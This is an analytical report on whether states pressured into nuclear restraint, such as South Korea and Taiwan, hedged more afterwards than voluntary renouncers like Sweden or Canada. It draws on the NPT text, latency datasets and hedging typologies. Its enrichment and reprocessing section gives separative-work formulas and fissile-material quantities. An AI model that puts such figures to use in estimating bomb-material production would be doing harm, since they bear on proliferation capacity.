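# Did states pressured into nuclear restraint hedge more than states that renounced weapons voluntarily?

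## The treaty, the fuel technology and the states compared

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to make a nuclear bomb, known as nuclear latency, between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them went on to acquire an arsenal. Some of the others stopped under American threats, most famously South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, while others, such as Sweden, the Netherlands and Canada, gave up the option with little outside pressure. The question is whether the states that were threatened hedged more afterwards, meaning that they deliberately kept the means to build a bomb fairly quickly without deciding to build one.

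Counting which states hedged cannot show whether pressure caused the hedging, because Washington pressed hardest on governments that were already working on a weapon, and those governments usually had a dangerous neighbour or had begun to doubt their protector. *Nuclear U-Turns*, a 2006 article by Hersman and Peters on the two Asian cases, traces South Korea's interest to the Nixon Doctrine of 1969, under which Asian allies were to do more for their own defence, and to the withdrawal of 24,000 American troops over the next few years. Taiwan's interest followed China's first nuclear test in 1964. Even without American pressure, both states would have had stronger reasons than Canada to keep a nuclear option open. If they hedged later, the pressure may have caused it, or the original motive may have outlasted the pressure.

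The bias can also run the other way. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle laboratories and return plutonium, so a state that gave in to threats could end up with less capacity to hedge than a state that was never pressured. There are too few cases to separate these effects statistically, so the comparison has to rely mainly on the histories. All of these states eventually joined the treaty, which gives the histories a common reference point.

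### What non-nuclear states promise and receive

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

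The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, a non-nuclear state undertakes not to accept nuclear weapons, or control over them, from anyone; not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them; and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot avoid it by saying that its device is for civilian uses such as digging canals. However, Article II does not define "manufacture", and it does not limit the knowledge or materials a state may accumulate short of manufacture.

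Article III also requires each non-nuclear state to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to all source material (chiefly natural uranium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it carries them out. The state negotiates an agreement with the IAEA, alone or with other states, and has eighteen months from the start of talks to bring it into force. South Korea signed its agreement on 31 October 1975 and brought it into force on 14 November, only about half a year after ratifying the treaty, according to the IAEA's *Korea, Republic of* (2026), a register of the country's agreements.

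In exchange, the non-nuclear states get three things. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V offers them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that has since died out. Article VI requires every party, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

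No party to the treaty promises to defend a member that has renounced nuclear weapons. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States made separate declarations in June 1968 that they would seek Security Council action to help a non-nuclear party facing nuclear aggression. When Indonesia signed in 1970, it objected that a guarantee to prevent such an attack mattered more than action afterwards. States with a powerful ally relied on that ally's security guarantee instead. West Germany, for example, stated when it ratified the treaty that it understood NATO would continue to ensure its security.

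### Signing, ratifying and leaving

Signature and ratification are separate acts, often years apart. A signature records a government's approval of the text. Ratification, which usually follows a vote in parliament, binds the state once it deposits the document in London, Moscow or Washington. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) treats a signature as acceptance without legal commitment. That is slightly too strong, since international law expects a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify. But a state that has only signed the NPT has no obligation under Article III to conclude a safeguards agreement or accept inspectors.

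Several governments openly delayed ratifying the treaty after they signed it. Indonesia declared that its signature was in no way a decision to ratify, and it did not ratify until 1979. The Swiss government announced in 1969 that it would not put the treaty to parliament until enough other states had joined, and it ratified in 1977. West Germany waited for an agreement between the IAEA and EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear authority, and deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975, the same day as Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A long gap between signature and ratification is therefore weak evidence of reluctance unless the reason for it is known.

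Leaving the treaty is easier than joining it. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. The state makes this judgement itself, and no body has the power under the treaty to reject it. No article covers what happens to the plants and materials that the state acquired as a member. Governments paid attention to the withdrawal clause from the start. Japan quoted it in the statement that accompanied its signature, and West Germany recorded that it would remain free to protect its supreme interests under the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The treaty's initial term was only 25 years, but the parties made it permanent in May 1995.

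Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended that notice one day before it took effect, and revived it on 10 January 2003. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), from Bhutan's Office of the Attorney General, recounts North Korea's argument that it had already served the notice period and did not need to give notice again. In February 2003, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards agreement. Treaty members still disagree about whether North Korea has left.

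### Enrichment, reprocessing and the shortened road to a bomb

The treaty permits a non-nuclear state to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, provided that the purpose is peaceful and IAEA safeguards cover the material. The words "enrichment" and "reprocessing" do not appear in its text, but Article III applies safeguards to material that a state is producing, processing or using, and regulates exports of equipment for the "processing, use or production of special fissionable material". The drafters evidently expected non-nuclear members to have such plants.

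The extent of this right is disputed. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching website, criticise the negotiators for leaving the right to peaceful nuclear energy largely undefined where it touches the production of nuclear explosive fuels. Governments that wanted the technology interpreted the right for themselves. West Germany's note of 1969 held that nobody could refuse a member equipment or materials merely by alleging a possible military use, and Japan adopted almost the same wording in 1970. The German note also quoted an American assurance of May 1968 that the treaty would not bar anyone from fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissionable material than they consume. A breeder programme needs reprocessing, because the new plutonium must be extracted from the fuel before it can be used. Such declarations do not bind other parties, but they show which rights these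 governments thought they were keeping.

Both processes yield fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which is the hardest ingredient of a bomb to obtain.

Enrichment starts from natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90 percent. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than one percent, so a plant has to separate them by mass. Operators usually convert the uranium into a gas and spin it at high speed in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, the gas passes through a long series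 of them, called a cascade.

Most of the effort comes at the beginning. Engineers measure it in separative work units. To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)],

where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent takes about 193 units, starting from natural uranium. About 143 of them go on reaching 4 percent, which is ordinary reactor fuel, and about 177 on reaching 20 percent. The reason is that natural uranium contains some 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and fuel at 4 percent contains 24. By the time a plant has made reactor fuel it has already thrown out most of what a bomb-maker does not want.

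A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of such fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 units of enrichment work to produce. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, to be the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Producing that amount at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 units. In theory, a plant that fuels one such reactor could therefore make enough for about twenty bombs a year if its owner rearranged the cascades. If it started from a stock of finished reactor fuel, it would need only a quarter of the work for each bomb.

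Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and, after two quick decays, becomes plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Spent fuel from a power reactor contains about one percent plutonium. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, without sorting by weight. The difficulty is the radiation, which forces operators to work by remote control behind thick shielding. Twenty tonnes of spent fuel yield about 200 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's threshold quantity is 8 kilograms. Plutonium from fuel that has spent years in a power reactor is awkward to use in weapons, so designers prefer fuel that has spent only a short time there. This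 is why certain heavy-water reactors caused alarm. Hersman and Peters note that in 1973 Taiwan began to run one of the type that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

A government that has neither kind of plant and decides on a bomb must first build one, which takes years and is hard to hide. One that already has a plant can divert material from it, or give notice of withdrawal under Article X and then use the plant openly for weapons. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Inspectors can report a diversion but cannot stop it. A government may want such a plant for ordinary industrial reasons, since it makes fuel for power stations and can reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but owning one gives the state latency whatever its intentions.

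### The nine states

The main comparison covers nine states. The dates below come from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the status list that the US State Department keeps as one of the treaty's three depositaries. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database gives the same dates for every state except Taiwan, which it omits. The entries for protector and threat are simplified and describe the late 1960s and the 1970s.

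| State | Signed | Ratified | Protector | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 | United States, by treaty | North Korea |
| Taiwan | 1 July 1968 | 27 January 1970 | United States, by treaty until the end of 1979 | People's Republic of China |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | United States, through NATO | Soviet Union and its allies |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | United States, by treaty | Soviet Union and China |
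| Sweden | 19 August 1968 | 9 January 1970 | None by treaty (neutral) | Soviet Union |
| Switzerland | 27 November 1969 | 9 March 1977 | None (neutral) | A Soviet attack or a general war in Europe |
| Netherlands | 20 August 1968 | 2 May 1975 | United States, through NATO | Soviet Union and its allies |
| Canada | 23 July 1968 | 8 January 1969 | United States, through NATO and joint air defence | Soviet Union |
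| Australia | 27 February 1970 | 23 January 1973 | United States, through the ANZUS pact | China; Indonesia in the early 1960s |

Seven of the nine states had an American security commitment of some kind, which reduced their need for a bomb and gave Washington a commitment it could withdraw. Sweden and Switzerland had no such guarantee, so the United States had only weaker tools there, such as its control over supplies of nuclear fuel and arms.

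Taiwan's treaty status is disputed. The government in Taipei signed and ratified the treaty as the Republic of China. When Beijing joined in 1992, it declared that signature and ratification illegal and void. The United States regards Taiwan as bound, and the authorities in Taiwan have undertaken to comply. Taiwan lost its IAEA membership after its expulsion from the United Nations in 1971, but inspections continued under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Hersman and Peters report that some Taiwanese claimed nuclear-weapon-state status for Taiwan, arguing that there was one China and that it had tested a bomb before 1967.

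Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1970, more than six years before the United States threatened, in 1976–77, to cut off its reactor fuel and freeze arms sales. It was setting up a secret weapons project when it joined, so joining did not end the project and was not a result of the American pressure.

South Korea signed the treaty on the first day, in 1968, and ratified it in April 1975, the year Washington moved against its weapons programme. Hersman and Peters write that Seoul signed because of that pressure, but the signature came years earlier. Even the ratification came before the summer when, on their account, Korean officials hinted at a bomb and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger threatened to withdraw American troops. Weapons-related research continued through 1976. For both countries, later conduct is better judged from the end of such research than from the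 date of ratification.

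## What nuclear hedging is and how it is measured

In *Never Say Never Again*, an article from the winter of 2002–03, Ariel Levite described nuclear hedging as a national strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". He was trying to explain why so few countries had built nuclear weapons, when forecasters in the 1960s had expected dozens to do so. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. He also argued that scholars had paid too little attention to governments that slowed down or reversed course, some of which, he said, had settled into hedging.

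Pursuit means that a government has decided to build a bomb and is working towards one. Rollback is a sustained reduction in a state's intent or capacity to get one. Hedging lies between the two, and a state can reach it by adding options to a civilian programme or by giving up a weapons programme but keeping parts of it. A government that yields to an American threat may therefore hedge rather than give up the option altogether. Hersman and Peters thought South Korea and Taiwan had done something like this. They compared both programmes to a rheostat that the governments turned up and down as circumstances changed, and wrote that both kept their options open until the last possible moment.

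### Hedging, latency and secrecy

Writers often use "hedging" and "latency" interchangeably, but Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguish them by motive in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. In their account, a hedging state deliberately creates a weapons option, while a latent state accumulates similar capabilities through peaceful or other military work without planning to create one.

Others define latency without reference to motive. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define it as possession of an operational enrichment or reprocessing capability. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a report on a 2014 workshop, extends it to materials, resources and expertise, including the tacit knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. A definition that leaves out motive is more useful for comparing states, because observers can usually establish that a plant exists long before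 they can establish why a government wanted it. By such a definition, Japan and the Netherlands both have latency, but whether either hedges depends on its government's intentions.

Concealed nuclear work is good evidence that someone had something to hide, but it does not show how far the government meant to go. A secret experiment may be part of a weapons programme or a hedge, or its scientists may have wanted to avoid the paperwork. A government can also hedge openly, with every plant under inspection, or pursue a bomb openly if nobody is strong enough to stop it.

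The most advanced stage of hedging is what Levite and Dalton call the nuclear threshold, the point at which a state could make at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. States that have already made the cores and components are past the threshold. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s and needed only hours or days to assemble a weapon. Levite and Dalton compare the sequence to climbing a mountain, because on the lower path observers cannot tell casual walkers from people who mean to reach the summit. They acknowledge that analysts have no agreed way to define or measure even the threshold. Possible signs include enrichment above 20 percent and experiments in imploding heavy metals.

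### Narang's three kinds of hedger

The political scientist Vipin Narang classifies states by strategy. According to the Arms Control Association's review of his book *Seeking the Bomb*, he asks how governments go after nuclear weapons, which lets him avoid measuring latency directly. He distinguishes six strategies, three of hedging and three of active pursuit.

A technical hedger acquires the means to build a nuclear weapon as a by-product of civilian nuclear energy. It may produce fissile material below weapons grade, but it does no work on bomb design. Only people on the fringes of politics, the armed forces or the energy establishment are interested in a weapon. Argentina and Brazil were technical hedgers for years.

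Insurance hedgers shorten the time they would need to build a bomb in case an ally abandons them or a threat grows. The signs include seeking control over the whole fuel cycle, doing some theoretical work on explosives, and having rockets or aircraft that have other uses but could carry a warhead. Hedging also gives the government bargaining power, because a protector that dislikes proliferation has a reason to keep its promises. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about the book, gives Japan and Germany as examples.

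A hard hedger goes further. It can produce weapons-grade material, or nearly can, works on weapon designs and delivery vehicles, and may set up an organisation to manage an arsenal. Whether to build the bomb is a subject of mainstream political debate, and the government stops short because it cannot or will not decide. Narang classifies Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

The three active strategies are sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. Sprinting means building openly and fast. In sheltered pursuit, a tolerant great power keeps others from interfering. Hiding puts secrecy ahead of speed. A review from NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes hiding as the only option for pariah states and for states like Taiwan and South Korea. Narang groups Sweden and Switzerland, which renounced the bomb under little pressure, with the hedgers, and Taiwan,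 which the United States threatened, with the hiders. The dates he attaches to each label matter a good deal.

| State | Narang's coding |
|---|---|
| South Korea | Hiding 1970–74, insurance hedging since 1975 |
| Taiwan | Insurance hedging 1967–74, hiding 1974–88 |
| West Germany, later Germany | Insurance hedging since 1956 |
| Japan | Insurance hedging since 1954 |
| Sweden | Hard hedging 1945–66 |
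| Switzerland | Hard hedging 1945–69 |
| Australia | Insurance hedging 1956–73 |
| Netherlands, Canada | Not among his 29 nuclear aspirants |

Narang codes a state until it abandons the nuclear option or gets the bomb. Sweden's entry ends two years before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Switzerland's in the year it signed, and Australia's in the year it ratified, so their hedging came before their renunciation. He codes South Korea, West Germany and Japan as still hedging, and Taiwan as hiding for eighteen years after it ratified. Counting the hedgers in his list without checking the dates would therefore give the wrong answer about who hedged after renouncing.

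The table cannot settle whether pressure led to hedging. Narang's theory assigns states to the insurance category partly because they have a formal alliance with a superpower, so using his label to test whether doubts about a protector cause hedging would be partly circular. He reports that the theory correctly predicts 40 of 46 strategies, but he also decided which strategy each state had followed. He concedes that outsiders would struggle to tell the kinds of hedger apart while events were under way, because much of the work that distinguishes them is secret.

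### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach, who counted 31 latent states, avoided most of these judgements by recording facilities. Their Nuclear Latency dataset has one entry for each enrichment or reprocessing plant.

Researchers looked for enrichment and reprocessing plants in the 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was unlikely to manage such a plant. For each country, they searched trade journals, IAEA records and the press. They listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and most had five or more. They ruled a country out only when at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. That removed 38 countries and left 31.

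The count includes any plant on which construction started, even if it never ran. Two technologies on the same site count as two plants, and a plant that moves counts again. The total for 1939 to 2012 is 241 plants. The number in operation peaked in 1987, at 99 plants in 22 countries. About 40 percent were laboratories, 30 percent pilot plants and 30 percent commercial plants.

Fuhrmann and Tkach also recorded what each plant was for. They classed a plant as military if sources tied it to a weapons programme, if it made or was meant to make material for bombs, or if the armed forces helped build or run it. Twenty-two of the 31 countries had at least one such plant. Twenty-one countries had built at least one in secret, meaning the outside world did not know of it when work began. All ten countries that went on to acquire nuclear weapons had built plants for that purpose, so twelve of the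 21 that did not acquire them also had military plants.

The military label misses hedging, however. Fuhrmann and Tkach wrote that Japan may have built its plants to keep the bomb option open, but under their rules the plants were civilian because no weapons programme was running at the time. A government that hedges openly with civilian plants therefore looks the same in the data as one that only wants reactor fuel. Whitlark and Mehta, working with a similar list of 32 latent states, counted by weapons programme instead of by plant. They found that 17 of the 22 unarmed states had run a programme at some time, the exceptions being Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. How suspicious a state's past looks therefore depends on whether researchers consider the purpose of its plants or its government's past attempts to build weapons.

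Fuhrmann and Tkach first used the dataset to test whether latency protects a state. They took an existing statistical model of conflict from 1945 to 2000, in which each observation is a possible challenger, a possible target and a year, and added a variable for whether each side had at least one working plant and no weapons. A target with latency was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a militarised dispute, with everything else in the model held at its average. This result held when they controlled for active bomb programmes. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result disappeared once the model included whether the challenger had a bomb programme.

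If the protective effect is real, a threatened state has a reason to want a plant even if its officials never mention a bomb. The finding is a correlation, though, and was presented as far from definitive. The analysis counts a laboratory that separates a few grams of plutonium the same as a commercial enrichment plant. Latent states may also have escaped attack for reasons the model left out, such as the value of their alliances. Whitlark and Mehta suspect, based on their own research, that the deterrent benefit is overstated.

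In a 2024 book chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann sets out three ways in which an unarmed state's nuclear programme might discourage an attack: the state might respond by building a bomb, it might build one during a long conflict and use it later, or the attacker might doubt that it is really unarmed. He considers latency a path to greater security, but one with serious obstacles. He also divides latency into partial and full. Roughly, a state has partial latency if it has only laboratory-scale work or an unfinished plant, and full latency once it operates a larger plant. This division corrects the crudest feature of the earlier test, but it still measures only capacity, not what a government wants.

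### Scoring intent

In a study begun in October 2005, researchers at the US National Defense University tried to score states' nuclear intent directly. They identified 18 states that had made a voluntary and sustained reduction in their intent or capability to have nuclear weapons, including five of the nine compared here: Australia, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. They used "voluntary" loosely. They excluded countries whose programmes ended largely through the use of force, such as Iraq, but kept South Korea and Taiwan, although Hersman and Peters, who led the study, write that both reversed course under "tremendous" American pressure.

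In February 2006, a panel of 13 former officials and scholars assessed each case. They scored each state's capability at the height of its programme and at its lowest point after rollback, combining its access to fissile material, its work on weapons and its missiles into one score. They rated intent on a four-step scale of rejection, passive hedge, active hedge and active pursuit. They then scored both capability and intent again for 2006.

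The study team gave the expert panel a list of signs to look for, including secret or parallel programmes, a lack of openness, breaches of IAEA safeguards, military involvement in nuclear work, debate in government or in public about an arsenal, a state's standing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and equipment kept without a civilian or conventional use. An inspector could check some of these, but others, such as the significance of a public debate, depend on interpretation. The team left the experts to weigh the signs against one another.

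The experts placed Taiwan at active pursuit at its peak and at passive hedge after rollback. South Korea went from active hedge to passive hedge. Taiwan also lost its ability to produce fissile material, while South Korea's more modest capability changed little. Hersman and Peters conclude that Taiwan's rollback was deeper, and Taiwan did move further. But the end point matters more for the question of who hedged after pressure. Neither country reached rejection, and the experts still placed both at passive hedge in 2006.

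By 2006, the panel also rated both countries' capability higher than just after rollback. Their industries and scientific workforces had grown for decades, which increased their capacity to build a bomb. Hersman and Peters call this technology creep, and it happens whatever a government intends. Measuring hedging by capability alone would therefore make a state appear to hedge more each year as it grew richer.

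The panel and Narang disagree about both South Korea and Taiwan. Narang treats South Korea in the early 1970s as a hider, which is a form of active pursuit, while the panel put its peak one step lower. Narang no longer codes Taiwan after 1988, but the panel considered it a passive hedger in 2006. So whether Taiwan hedged after it gave in to the United States depends on which experts one follows. They may disagree because they used different thresholds. A state could be a passive hedger on the panel's scale with little more than a capable industry and a government that had never quite ruled out the bomb, whereas Narang requires a more deliberate strategy.

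### Capacity and conduct can rank states in opposite orders

The Netherlands has a commercial enrichment plant through its share in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. It ranks near the top of the unarmed states by any measure of capacity. Yet there is no known sign that a Dutch government wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. The plant has been public from the start, serves civilian purposes and is accessible to inspectors. On the panel's indicators, the Netherlands would probably be rated at rejection, the lowest step.

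South Korea had no enrichment or reprocessing plant of pilot or commercial size after its weapons programme ended. But its scientists carried out small enrichment and plutonium experiments until 1982, and in 2000 they used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium to 77 percent, which Seoul admitted in 2004. The quantities were far below what a bomb needs. South Korea counts as latent only if a researcher includes laboratories. If hedging is measured by conduct, South Korea ranks well above the Netherlands, because it secretly did work that it had a duty to report.

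The Netherlands ranks first on capacity, with South Korea far behind, but the order is reversed on conduct. Adding the two scores would put both countries somewhere in the middle and misrepresent them.

Japan shows that even the two measures together may not be enough to identify hedging. Its plants are large and its programme is open, so it looks much like the Netherlands on both. Whitlark and Mehta call it arguably the most advanced latent state but describe its current aspirations as purely civilian. Narang classifies it as hedging since 1954. Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but see little public evidence of active plans to do so. The dispute is about what Japanese leaders wanted the plants for, not about the plants or inspections themselves, and only evidence about the leaders' discussions and decisions can settle it.

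Evidence about intentions can also mislead. Levite (2019) later argued in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence estimates and many of the academic studies that followed had been too alarmist, seeing an intent to get the bomb in states that had little or none. He attributed the mistake largely to a failure to consider other motives, even for activity that seemed aimed at a weapon. One such motive is bargaining. Hersman and Peters write that Seoul regarded nuclear weapons as a major bargaining chip against threats to withdraw American troops, and Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany's use of its latent capacity to drive a hard bargain with Washington. A government bargaining this way has an interest in looking more determined to get a weapon than it is.

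Levite's warning applies especially to states that came under pressure. The United States watched Taiwan's programme closely after discovering it, so observers were more likely to find suspicious activity there than in a country nobody was worried about. If the pressured states have longer records of ambiguous conduct, part of the difference may be due to greater scrutiny. The records can also understate hedging. Washington took almost nine years to uncover Taiwan's first programme and about four to discover South Korea's, even though both governments depended on it for protection. Some secret work may never have come to light.

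### Three yardsticks

This report scores the nine states separately on three measures, so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on another.

The first measure, plants held, covers the enrichment and reprocessing facilities that a state owned, shared or was building, and whether they were laboratories, pilot plants or commercial plants. It indicates latency, but a large plant with a clear civilian purpose is not by itself evidence of hedging.

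The second is covert or unreported work, meaning sites and experiments that a state hid from the IAEA or from the ally to which it had promised restraint. The evidence is usually firm once it emerges, but whether it emerges depends on how hard anyone looked. A small experiment may also reflect the curiosity of a few scientists more than a government's plan.

The third is official interest, meaning evidence that ministers, senior officials or military planners wanted to keep the ability to build a bomb. It comes closest to Levite's idea of hedging as a strategy, but it is also the easiest to misread, because officials may exaggerate to impress an ally and the papers that would correct the impression may still be secret. The case for hedging is strongest when a state had both documented official interest and the plants or hidden work that would have made a bomb feasible.

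All three apply from when a state stopped its weapons work or, if it had none, from when it ratified the treaty. Sweden's long debate about a bomb before 1966 and South Korea's weapons research before it gave in to pressure therefore do not count as hedging after renunciation.

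## What makes a renunciation coerced

A renunciation counts as coerced if a stronger state threatened the government with a loss unless it stopped weapons work or joined the NPT, and the government then complied. The threat might be to withdraw troops, arms, reactor fuel, loans or the alliance itself.

Coercion requires a demand, and this condition matters because protectors often hurt their allies without asking for anything. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance*, a study of American alliances, that Washington barely consulted Seoul before seeking to withdraw troops from South Korea in 1970 and again in 1977. Seoul could not have kept the troops by giving something up, so neither move was coercion, however alarming.

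Whether a state faces a threat or an offer depends on what it already had and could reasonably expect to keep. A supplier that sells reactor fuel on condition that the buyer uses it peacefully is making an offer, because the buyer gains something it did not have and is free to refuse. Once the buyer's power stations run on that fuel, the supplier is making a threat if it warns that it will stop deliveries unless the government closes a laboratory the contract never mentioned.

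*The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, lists three conditions for a threat of sanctions to deter: the target must find the threat credible, the harm from sanctions must outweigh the benefits of a bomb, and the target must believe it can avoid sanctions by holding back. The third condition matters because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to change course.

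### Four events under one label

When writers say that Washington forced a state into restraint, they may mean that it made the state join the NPT, made it stop weapons work, denied it equipment, or reassured it. A state can experience all four, in any order, and each should affect later hedging differently.

Joining the treaty subjects a government to legal duties and inspections, but it can ratify and continue weapons work in secret, as Taiwan did. Lanoszka writes that the United States strong-armed Seoul into ratifying as part of a campaign from 1974 to 1976. The best-known threat, to withdraw American troops, came after ratification, so any pressure to ratify must have taken another form.

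Stopping weapons work has a larger effect, because a state can lose its plants, materials and research teams. A government that has lost all of these is less able to hedge, even if it resents the loss.

Suppliers who refuse to sell a state equipment limit what it can do but do not change what it wants. Replying to critics in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of his book on American non-proliferation policy, Miller says that the United States intervened to stop or limit transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to both South Korea and Taiwan. Such a refusal is coercive only if the supplier uses it to demand something. It may also encourage hedging, since the government still wants the equipment and may look for another seller or build it at home.

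Reassurance involves no threat. Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional forces the protector keeps on or near their territory, more than by its declarations or even its nuclear weapons. Those forces would fight from the first day and might delay an attacker until reinforcements arrive. A state that trusts such a guarantee has less reason to hedge. But the protector can also threaten to withdraw those forces.

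### Gerzhoy's argument for threatening an ally

The usual view is that security guarantees prevent proliferation by making a bomb unnecessary. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argued that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Miller (2016) set out the steps of this argument in a review of the article, *Article Review 50*.

Gerzhoy argues that a government with a dangerous neighbour can never be fully confident that its protector will still be willing to fight for it in future, however firm the commitment looks today. It will therefore want its own bomb as well as a guarantee, in case it is abandoned. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. They included South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, all of which hosted large numbers of American troops and American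 nuclear weapons.

If an ally still wants insurance despite its protector's guarantee, strengthening the guarantee will not end the ally's weapons work. The protector has to threaten to withdraw its protection unless the work stops. It must also promise to maintain or increase its commitment if the ally complies, because an ally that expects to lose its protection anyway gains nothing by complying. Whether the threat and promise succeed depends on how far the ally relies on the protector for its defence.

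The count of twelve supports the first step less firmly than it seems to, because Washington gave guarantees to states that faced serious threats, and those states already had the strongest motives to want a bomb. The count does show that protection often failed to end their interest in one.

Korda (2018) argued from historical cases that a protector relying only on guarantees, or only on threats, is likely to push an ally into hedging. If he is right, how a protector applies pressure may matter as much as whether it does. An ally that received both a threat and a convincing guarantee might hedge less than one that received only the threat.

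### West Germany from the 1954 pledge to the 1969 signature

Gerzhoy's test case is West Germany, which had about as strong a guarantee as any American ally. It hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, and its own forces had physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO scheme. The political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs offer a rival theory, in which an ally should see no benefit in a bomb when its protector faces the same main threat and can deal with it. Miller points out that West Germany met that condition but was still interested in nuclear weapons.

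West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954 in exchange for political sovereignty. It had reason to reconsider in July 1956, when the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was losing confidence in the reliability of the United States. That October he moved Franz Josef Strauss from minister for atomic affairs to minister of defence. By December 1957 West Germany had begun a secret project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

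Adenauer continued to treat the 1954 pledge as conditional. When President Kennedy asked whether it still held, Adenauer said it did, as long as circumstances remained unchanged. The State Department then studied what he had meant. In the same period, as Adenauer moved closer to de Gaulle, American officials raised the prospect of leaving Europe to defend itself.

Washington also tried an inducement, the Multilateral Force. This proposed NATO nuclear force, with crews from several countries, would have given West Germany a share in allied nuclear weapons. Britain and France would not support it, other allies lost enthusiasm, and the Soviet Union refused to accept any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. The Johnson administration dropped the plan. On Gerzhoy's account, this weakened the American promise, and Bonn again showed interest in acquiring nuclear weapons.

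When the NPT opened for signature, Strauss was finance minister in a coalition government. He led the opposition to the treaty because he feared it would limit Germany's options, while the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, led the supporters (Payne 2026, *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*). Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election and signed the treaty in November. His government attached conditions, including that the American nuclear guarantee would continue.

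Gerzhoy concludes that Bonn gave up its nuclear ambitions only because the United States combined coercion with assurances, and Miller found the evidence convincing. But the timing suggests that domestic politics also mattered a good deal. Bonn depended on American protection throughout 1968 and 1969, yet the grand coalition did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Brandt's government signed it within weeks of taking office. American pressure may have convinced German politicians that they would have to sign eventually, but it does not explain why they signed when they did.

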